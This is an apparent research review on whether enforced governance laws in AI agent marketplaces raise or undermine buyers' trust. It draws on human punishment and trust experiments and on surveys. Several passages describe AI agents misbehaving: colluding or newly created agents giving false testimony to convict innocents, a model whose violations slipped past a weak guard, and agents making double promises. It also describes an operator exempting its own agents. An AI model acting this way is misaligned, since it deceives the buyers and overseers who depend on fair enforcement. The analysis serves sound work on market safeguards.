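False testimony is therefore powerful. If the shipping agent were innocent, a single liar with a reputation of 0.97 could bring the probability of guilt to 62%, and seven liars with reputations of 0.75 could bring it to 51%. New identities make the problem worse, because an agent with no recorded offences has a reputation of 1, which gives its testimony unlimited weight. A liar that has just joined could convict any agent with an imperfect record at a 100% probability of guilt. If two agents with perfect records contradict each other, the formula divides by zero.

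Each wrong verdict makes the next more likely, because the innocent agent's word counts for less in later cases, while its accusers are due a reward for testifying. Colluding agents can also protect a guilty ally by denying what happened, and the judge then treats the honest accuser as a liar. If everyone who knows about a violation profits from it, they can keep quiet. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that unreported violations go unpunished and that true and false reports may be hard to tell apart. A market that used this design would do better to give newcomers' testimony little weight at first, count several agents with one owner as a single witness, and decide as many cases as possible from records.

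### Adding to trust or replacing it

Urbano and colleagues build on a theory of business alliances in which confidence in a deal is the sum of trust and control, so a buyer who trusts a seller less can make up the difference with a stronger contract. They also cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that legal rules limit the risk of betrayal and so make it easier to decide to trust.

Luck, Munroe and colleagues (2004) argue instead, in *Trust and Norms for Interaction*, that agents' trust in each other matters less where strict rules and enforcement constrain every agent. They add that where most agents mean well, heavy control is only a hindrance. Durante similarly holds that prevention replaces trust between the parties.

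Which position fits a market depends largely on coverage. Suppose a check reveals any bad deal in advance, a bad deal loses $40, and 15.4% of deals are bad, as in BazaarBench. A check is then worth up to $6.16. If a law covers 80% of the bad deals and the enforcer stops 95% of those, 3.7% of deals are still bad and a check is worth $1.48. An agent that pays $1 per check should keep checking, and one that pays $2 should stop. With full coverage, a check would be worth about 31 cents, and both should rely on the enforcer. Enforcement can therefore replace trust in sellers only for the harms it covers.

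Agents that check sellers less under enforced rules may have come to trust the sellers more, or they may have replaced that trust with trust in the enforcer. An experimenter could find out which by switching the enforcer off and telling the agents. If they immediately went back to checking, they had been relying on the enforcer.

Good behaviour under a strict law is also weak evidence that a seller is honest, because a dishonest seller whose violations the enforcer blocks has the same record of completed deals as an honest one. An agent that took this record as proof of honesty would trust the seller too much in a market without the law. Publishing blocked attempts alongside completed deals would help buyers' agents distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones. There is a worry that enforcement can crowd out trust among people, too.

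## Whether people trust more when rules are enforced

Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how enforcement affects the way people deal with each other, mostly by giving small groups of strangers money to share in a laboratory. People cooperate more while somebody enforces a rule. Yet in several experiments, people who had been subject to an enforced rule trusted their partners less than people who had never been subject to one. Both findings matter for a market run on governance laws, although the participants were dealing with other people, not software agents.

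### Fines and cooperation

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. In a typical version, four players each get 10 points and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each player ends up with 20 points if everyone contributes everything, but only 10 if nobody contributes. However, players get back only half a point for each point they put in, so each player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

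A fine can increase contributions in two ways. It makes holding back expensive, and it gives each player a reason to expect the others, who face the same fine, to contribute. Only the second involves trust. Yamagishi tested a theory of this kind in the 1980s. *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Chen, Pillutla and Yao, 2009) reports that players in the experiments could also pay into a "penalty fund" used to identify and punish the least cooperative member of the group. Players did pay into it, and contributions to the pot rose.

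Yamagishi first ran the experiment in Japan and then repeated it with 48 groups of four Americans, with much the same results. Without the fund, the Americans trusted each other more and cooperated more than the Japanese did. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid into the fund, although the theory predicted they would.

Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange's *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers on games like this one. It measured each effect as *d*, the difference between the average contributions with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. For punishment, *d* was 0.70 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.80), so the average player in a group with punishment contributed more than about three quarters of players in groups without it did. For rewards, *d* was 0.51 (0.31 to 0.70), which is not reliably different from the effect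 of punishment. It was 0.61 in Yamagishi's Japanese experiment and 1.16 in the American one.

Results varied a lot from study to study. Balliet and colleagues put the standard deviation of the true effect of punishment at 0.53. If the true effects follow a bell curve, punishment would reduce cooperation in about 9% of settings. Three of their comparisons bear on an open market:

- Fines that the experimenter imposed worked about as well as fines that players imposed on each other, which is encouraging for a central enforcer.
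- Punishment worked better when the same players stayed together than when the experimenter reshuffled the groups after each round. Buyers and sellers who meet once are more like the reshuffled groups.
- Incentives worked better when somebody had to pay to use them. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, because paying to punish a free rider shows that one cares about the group. Software that fines automatically gives no such sign.

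All of these figures measure contributions. A player may contribute to avoid a fine without coming to trust anyone, and Balliet and colleagues excluded games designed to measure trust.

Enforcement may build trust, but it may also need trust to succeed. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) compared 83 studies from 18 societies. Players in these studies could pay to punish each other, and punishment raised cooperation more in societies where more people say that most others can be trusted. The average effect was 1.76 in the Netherlands and 1.04 in Switzerland, but 0.03 in Russia and −0.16 in Greece. However, trust alone explained only 11% of the variation, and Saudi Arabia had a high trust score but an effect of −0.15. Many countries also contributed only one study. The overall effect fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when Balliet and Van Lange adjusted for studies that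 had probably gone unpublished.

The failures happen partly because players in some societies punish the people who contribute most, as some language models did. A fixed law avoids this, so a market's law might depend less on its users' trust in each other than punishment does in these games.

### Trust in a crowd of sellers

Buyers at online auctions mostly deal with sellers they have never met, so they cannot rely on familiarity. Pavlou and Gefen (2002), in *Building Effective Online Marketplaces with Institution-Based Trust*, asked whether a market's own arrangements could replace familiarity. "Institution-based trust" is a buyer's belief that third parties have created conditions that help deals succeed. Like Minsky's trust based on regularity, it applies to sellers as a group.

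Pavlou and Gefen surveyed 274 people who had bought through Amazon's auctions. The buyers rated the effectiveness of three arrangements:

- feedback from earlier buyers
- an escrow service, which releases the payment only once the buyer is satisfied
- the guarantees offered by credit card companies

They also rated statements about the sellers, such as "Sellers in Amazon's auctions are in general honest." Buyers who thought more highly of the feedback system and the escrow service trusted the sellers more, even after Pavlou and Gefen took into account how well sellers had treated those buyers in the past. Buyers' opinions of card guarantees made no difference, possibly because card companies are not part of the market. Together with past experience, these ratings accounted for 57% of the variation in trust.

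Trust did not directly make buyers more likely to bid again. It was correlated with lower perceived risk and greater satisfaction, which were in turn correlated with plans to bid. The journal version, *Building Effective Online Marketplaces with Institution-Based Trust* (2004), followed up with buyers a year later and found that their plans were correlated with their actual behavior. It also found that buyers who trusted the company running the market trusted its sellers more. It reports support for a model in which all three arrangements, including card guarantees, build trust, so the earlier null result for cards is uncertain.

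This is the closest human evidence for the claim that an enforced law makes people willing to deal with strangers. But everyone in the survey used the same market with the same escrow service, so the survey compared only buyers who believed in the service with buyers who did not. A buyer who trusts Amazon's sellers for some other reason may well think better of the escrow service too. Only 18% of the people who received the invitation answered, and all of them were already customers, so the survey missed people who had stayed away out of distrust, whom a law would have to persuade.

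### What happens when the fine is removed

Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, developed a method for testing how enforcement affects trust between people by removing the enforcement and measuring the trust that remains. Some participants made decisions under a system that fined people for not cooperating, which was then removed, while others never had the system. In three experiments, participants who had experienced the system trusted their fellow group members less than participants who had not. Where trust had been high to begin with, the sanction also reduced cooperation.

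Chen and colleagues tested the same idea but let players see what the others did. In their first experiment, with 160 students in Hong Kong, some groups played five rounds with an incentive and then five without it. The incentive was either a six-point fine for contributing fewer than five points out of ten or a six-point bonus for the top contributor. Average contributions fell from 5.55 points to 3.86. In groups that never had an incentive, the average in the later rounds was 5.34.

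The second experiment measured trust directly. Groups of four students in the United States imagined that they were translating web pages from home, and each student decided how many of ten hours a day to give to a joint project. In the second of three simulated weeks, some groups faced a fine for the lowest contributor or a bonus for the highest. Others got an email from the project supervisor about the importance of group work, and the rest got nothing. After that week, everyone rated statements, including one about whether they could trust the others to put in their share of hours.

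| What groups got in week 2 | Hours, week 1 | Hours, week 2 | Hours, week 3 | Trust after week 2 (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or bonus | 4.45 | 6.04 | 3.07 | 2.98 |
| Moral appeal | 5.34 | 6.28 | 5.01 | 3.72 |
| Nothing | 4.89 | 4.58 | 3.03 | 3.34 |

Members of groups with a fine or bonus trusted their colleagues less than members of the groups left alone did, even though they had just seen their colleagues put in more hours. The evidence for this difference is weak. Chen and colleagues found a significant difference only after combining the groups that got nothing with those that got the appeal, and the appeal may itself have raised trust. The gap between 2.98 and 3.34 is smaller, and a rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that it would not be significant alone. By week 3, groups that had lost their incentive were contributing no less than groups that had never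 had one, which contradicts the first experiment.

The appeal resembles a written rule, since it stated what people should do but nothing enforced it. It raised contributions to about the same level as the incentives did, and contributions fell less afterwards. But only eight groups received the appeal, and they had been the most generous from the start.

A later test found no harm to cooperation. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) registered their hypothesis in advance and recruited 200 students in Japan, who each had 20 points to divide in every round. In half the groups, players who contributed too little during the first five rounds were fined 12 points. Contributions averaged 14.12 points with the fine and 8.51 without it. After the fine ended, the groups that had faced it still gave slightly more, 7.67 points compared with 5.72, though the difference could be due to chance. Mizuno and Shimizu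 point out that the groups without a fine gave unusually little, which left less room to detect a drop.

They read the earlier studies as agreeing that trust falls after a period of enforcement, but not on whether cooperation does. People may therefore think worse of each other and still behave much as they would have anyway. An operator that counts only completed deals would not notice this loss of trust.

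### Contracts and minimum requirements

Contracts can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan as showing that contracts hindered the growth of trust between people. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, the study concluded that binding contracts seemed to stop the parties from seeing cooperation "as indicative of trustworthiness". If two firms sign a binding agreement to avoid a polluting process and both comply, neither learns whether the other would have avoided the process without the agreement.

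In those studies, trust falls among people who watch others obey. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied the people being controlled. In their game, one player, the agent, has 120 units of money and chooses how much to pass to another, the principal, who receives double that amount. Before the agent chooses, the principal can set a minimum, such as 10 units, or leave the choice free. Most agents passed on less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust.

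Whether the principal gains from control then depends on how many agents are selfish. Suppose generous agents would pass on 30 units with no minimum but 20 with a minimum of 10, while selfish agents would pass on nothing with no minimum and 10 with it. Because transfers are doubled, the principal gains 20 units from each selfish agent by setting the minimum and loses 20 from each generous one, so control helps only if more than half of the agents are selfish. In Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, principals who set a minimum of 5 or 10 earned less on average than those who set none. With a minimum of 20, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

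The result has not replicated well. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment three times at the two lower minimums, with 364 students in Germany and Italy and a slightly modified version of the original software. Agents still tended to hold back when controlled, but only a little, and the loss rarely outweighed the gain from control.

Ploner and colleagues also gave participants the original study's questionnaire about imaginary workplaces. As in the original study, participants said that control would make them work less hard. Another 228 students played the game for a flat fee, so their choices cost them nothing, and control again did more harm than good. People seem to object to control more when they describe their reactions than when those reactions cost them money. A company that asks sellers whether a new law would put them off would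 probably get similarly exaggerated answers.

### Why people credit the rule

Chen and colleagues explain the loss of trust by how people interpret behaviour. When a strong outside force, such as a fine, could account for what someone did, observers give less credit to that person's character. Players who see others contribute under a fine attribute the contributions to the fine and expect them to stop when it ends.

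This inference can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose half of all sellers are honest and always deliver sound goods. The other half do so 40% of the time if nobody enforces a rule and 95% of the time if somebody does. After *n* sound deals in a row, the chance that a seller is honest is

1/(1 + *q*ⁿ),

where *q* is how often a dishonest seller delivers sound goods under the conditions in which the deals took place. The table shows what a buyer should then expect.

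| What the buyer has seen | Chance that the seller is honest | Next deal sound, rule enforced | Next deal sound, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 97.5% | 70% |
| Five sound deals under the rule | 56% | 98% | 74% |
| Five sound deals without a rule | 99% | almost 100% | 99% |

The buyer in the middle row has good reason to deal with the seller while the rule is enforced, but she learns almost nothing about him from doing so, so she has reason to hesitate once the rule is gone. The favourable evidence from marketplaces and the unfavourable evidence from the laboratory can therefore both be right, because trust was measured under different conditions.

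Robbins (2016) draws a similar distinction, arguing that constraints strongly increase trust when people attribute another's good conduct to the situation. A buyer who believes a seller behaves well because of a rule is confident while the rule lasts and wary after it ends.

The calculation does not explain why some participants in the experiments ended up with less trust than people who had never seen a sanction. The buyer's estimate for a market without the rule never drops below the 70% that she would have given a stranger, however many deals she sees under the rule. Mulder and colleagues suggest that the sanctioning system itself gives people the idea that others are selfish. In the example, buyers who see that a market needs policing may decide that fewer than half of its sellers are honest.

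Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found some evidence that fines can reduce people's trust in their group. Students were told they were in groups of four. Each had ten chips, and the group won a bonus if its members contributed 30 in total. Without a fine, a chip that a student kept was worth 1 guilder. With the fine, it was worth 1.25 guilders minus a fine of 0.25, so the incentives were the same. Students who had played with the fine were still more pessimistic about their group's chances of success, probably because the fine existed.

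### Whether software has goodwill to lose

In a market run on governance laws, sellers might react to the law controlling their agents, and buyers might react to seeing those agents obey.

A controller that checks messages gives the sellers' agents no obvious reason to do worse, but it could offend their owners. A shop that used to mention every scratch might then mention only those the law requires. This effect is likely to be small. Ploner and colleagues note that in Kosfeld and Falk's own experiment, agents stopped reacting badly when the minimum applied automatically rather than because the principal chose to impose it. A market's law applies to every seller and is usually in place before a seller joins, so it is hard to take as a personal insult.

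The case is less clear for buyers. Arguably, enforcement can crowd out trust only where people already believe in someone's good motives. People may credit a colleague with public spirit and stop doing so when a fine is introduced, but few buyers attribute kindness to a stranger's program that delivers tablets. If buyers already attribute an agent's conduct to how it was built, a law is just another part of its design. By Robbins's argument, a constraint should raise trust most under these conditions.

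However, the inference in the table requires only that agents differ in what they would do without the rule, not that they have goodwill. Agents do differ in this way. In Abdullah X's file experiment, one model was responsible for most of the violations that got past the weaker guard. A buyer who has seen an agent only under a strict enforcer cannot tell whether it runs on a model like that one. The buyer may also be trying to judge whether the firm behind the agent is honest, as much as whether its software is. A notice that the market blocks double promises might even alarm a buyer who didn't know that agents made them.

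The second argument is better because it depends on facts about agents, not on how people feel about machines, but its practical consequences are limited. As long as the enforcer works, a buyer can doubt every seller and still use the market with confidence. Her doubt matters when the enforcer fails, when the law doesn't cover a harm, or when she meets the same agent in a market without the law. She should be cautious in all three cases, so some of what psychologists call undermined trust would be calibrated trust here.

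The suspicion that a rule can create just by existing is different, because it may be unjustified. If agents rarely attempt violations, an operator could reduce this suspicion by publishing how often they do. Based on their research on people, Mizuno and Shimizu suggest that players who see others cooperate before a fine begins may go on trusting them after it ends. A market could similarly publish how agents behaved in a play-money trial without enforcement.

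### When an assurance makes people too confident

Buyers' overconfidence in the enforcer is a bigger worry than their distrust of sellers. *The Boundaries of Trust and Risk*, which used data from 398 buyers on eBay and Amazon, argues that trust in sellers affects buying only among people who think the market's institutions are moderately effective. People who consider the institutions useless will not risk buying from strangers, however honest the strangers seem, while people who consider the institutions very effective do not feel at risk and so stop considering whether sellers are honest.

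An excellent enforcer is meant to have this effect, because it saves buyers the trouble of judging each seller. But the study concerns how effective buyers believe the institutions are. A seal that reads "rules enforced on every listing" could produce the same belief whether the enforcer stopped 95% of violations or 8%, which is about the share that the title check stopped in BazaarBench.

Such a mistake can be costly. At BazaarBench's rate of bad deals, a check that costs $2 is worth $6.16 to a buyer who would lose $40 on each bad deal. Suppose she sees the seal, believes the law has cut the value of checking to $1.48, and stops. If the law has changed nothing, she saves $2 but gives up $6.16, which leaves her $4.16 a deal worse off than before the seal appeared.

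A true assurance can also mislead people if they think it covers a harm that it doesn't. The law might guarantee that a seller has the tablet, and a buyer might take the seal to mean that the tablet works. An honest operator would therefore state on the seal what the law doesn't cover. That would probably make the seal less persuasive, so operators have a reason to leave it out.

This kind of confidence may also collapse quickly. Pavlou and Gefen warn that a single bad experience with one seller could damage a buyer's opinion of the whole market. Chen and colleagues also expected trust to fall further when people saw somebody refuse to cooperate despite a sanction. If a buyer believed that no seller could cheat her, one fraud shows her that other sellers might be able to cheat her too.

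None of these studies tested people who use agents, let alone a multi-agent system. The evaluation of the assistant Fo did switch real guardrails on and off, but its "trust rate" counted violations and not anybody's trust. To fill the gap, an experimenter could give people money to spend through agents in four versions of one market:

| | Buyers learn of a law | Buyers learn of no law |
|---|---|---|
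| **The enforcer is on** | A true assurance | Protection that nobody knows about |
| **The enforcer is off** | A false assurance | No law |

Comparing the rows would show how much the enforcer improves deals, and comparing the columns would show how much the announcement changes people's willingness to delegate and to skip checks. If buyers delegated just as readily under the false assurance as under the true one, even after a dozen deals, they would be responding to the announcement regardless of whether the law was enforced. A final round with the law openly withdrawn would test whether people give software less credit for good behavior under a rule, as they do with colleagues. Because the false assurance deceives participants, the experimenter would have to repay their losses and explain the deception afterwards.

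### What people say they want

Surveys show strong demand for rules on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of 1,330 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation.

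The survey does not show that regulation would make these people trust AI. Support for regulation was highest among those with the least confidence. Of the people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said that the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Many people may therefore want rules because they distrust AI, and they could still distrust it once the rules are in place. To measure a law's effect on trust, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after it took effect, as well as similar people in places without it.

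Support for a rule can also depend on whether it already exists. In the guilder experiment, students were reluctant to introduce a fine unless they had learned that their group had failed. Students who already had the fine strongly supported keeping it, whether their group had succeeded or failed. They were also more pessimistic, and Mulder and colleagues suggest that a sanctioning system can create the need for itself. An operator whose users strongly support a law therefore can't assume that the law has made them more trusting, since it may have convinced them that they would not be safe without it.

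Use does not show trust either, so a market could not measure trust by counting its users. Among Annenberg's respondents, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, but only 17% expected it to be good for the country over the next ten years.

People also care who enforces the rules. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults in June 2026 about the most powerful AI models. Of those surveyed, 89% supported independent review of these models, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky one. But when asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the government, and more than half chose neither. Only 9% thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

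These questions concern laws that governments impose on AI makers, not rules that software applies to agents in a market. Still, the answers suggest that the public would be inclined to distrust a law that the operator writes and enforces for itself, even if its enforcer worked perfectly. That suspicion is reasonable, since the dishonest host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town easily exempted its own agents. Pavlou and Gefen, who quote the sociologist Susan Shapiro's question "who guards the guardians?", saw the same difficulty in online auctions.

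Groups of users may differ in which enforcer they trust. Among Republicans, 38% trusted the government more than Anthropic and 9% trusted Anthropic more, a wider gap than in the country as a whole. People's responses to punishment vary widely between countries, which suggests that differences in trust between countries could be larger still. An open market has users in many countries, so it can't choose an enforcer that all of them already trust. It can give them evidence that doesn't depend on the enforcer's reputation, such as the signed receipts that Kaul and colleagues designed, which an auditor chosen by the user could check.
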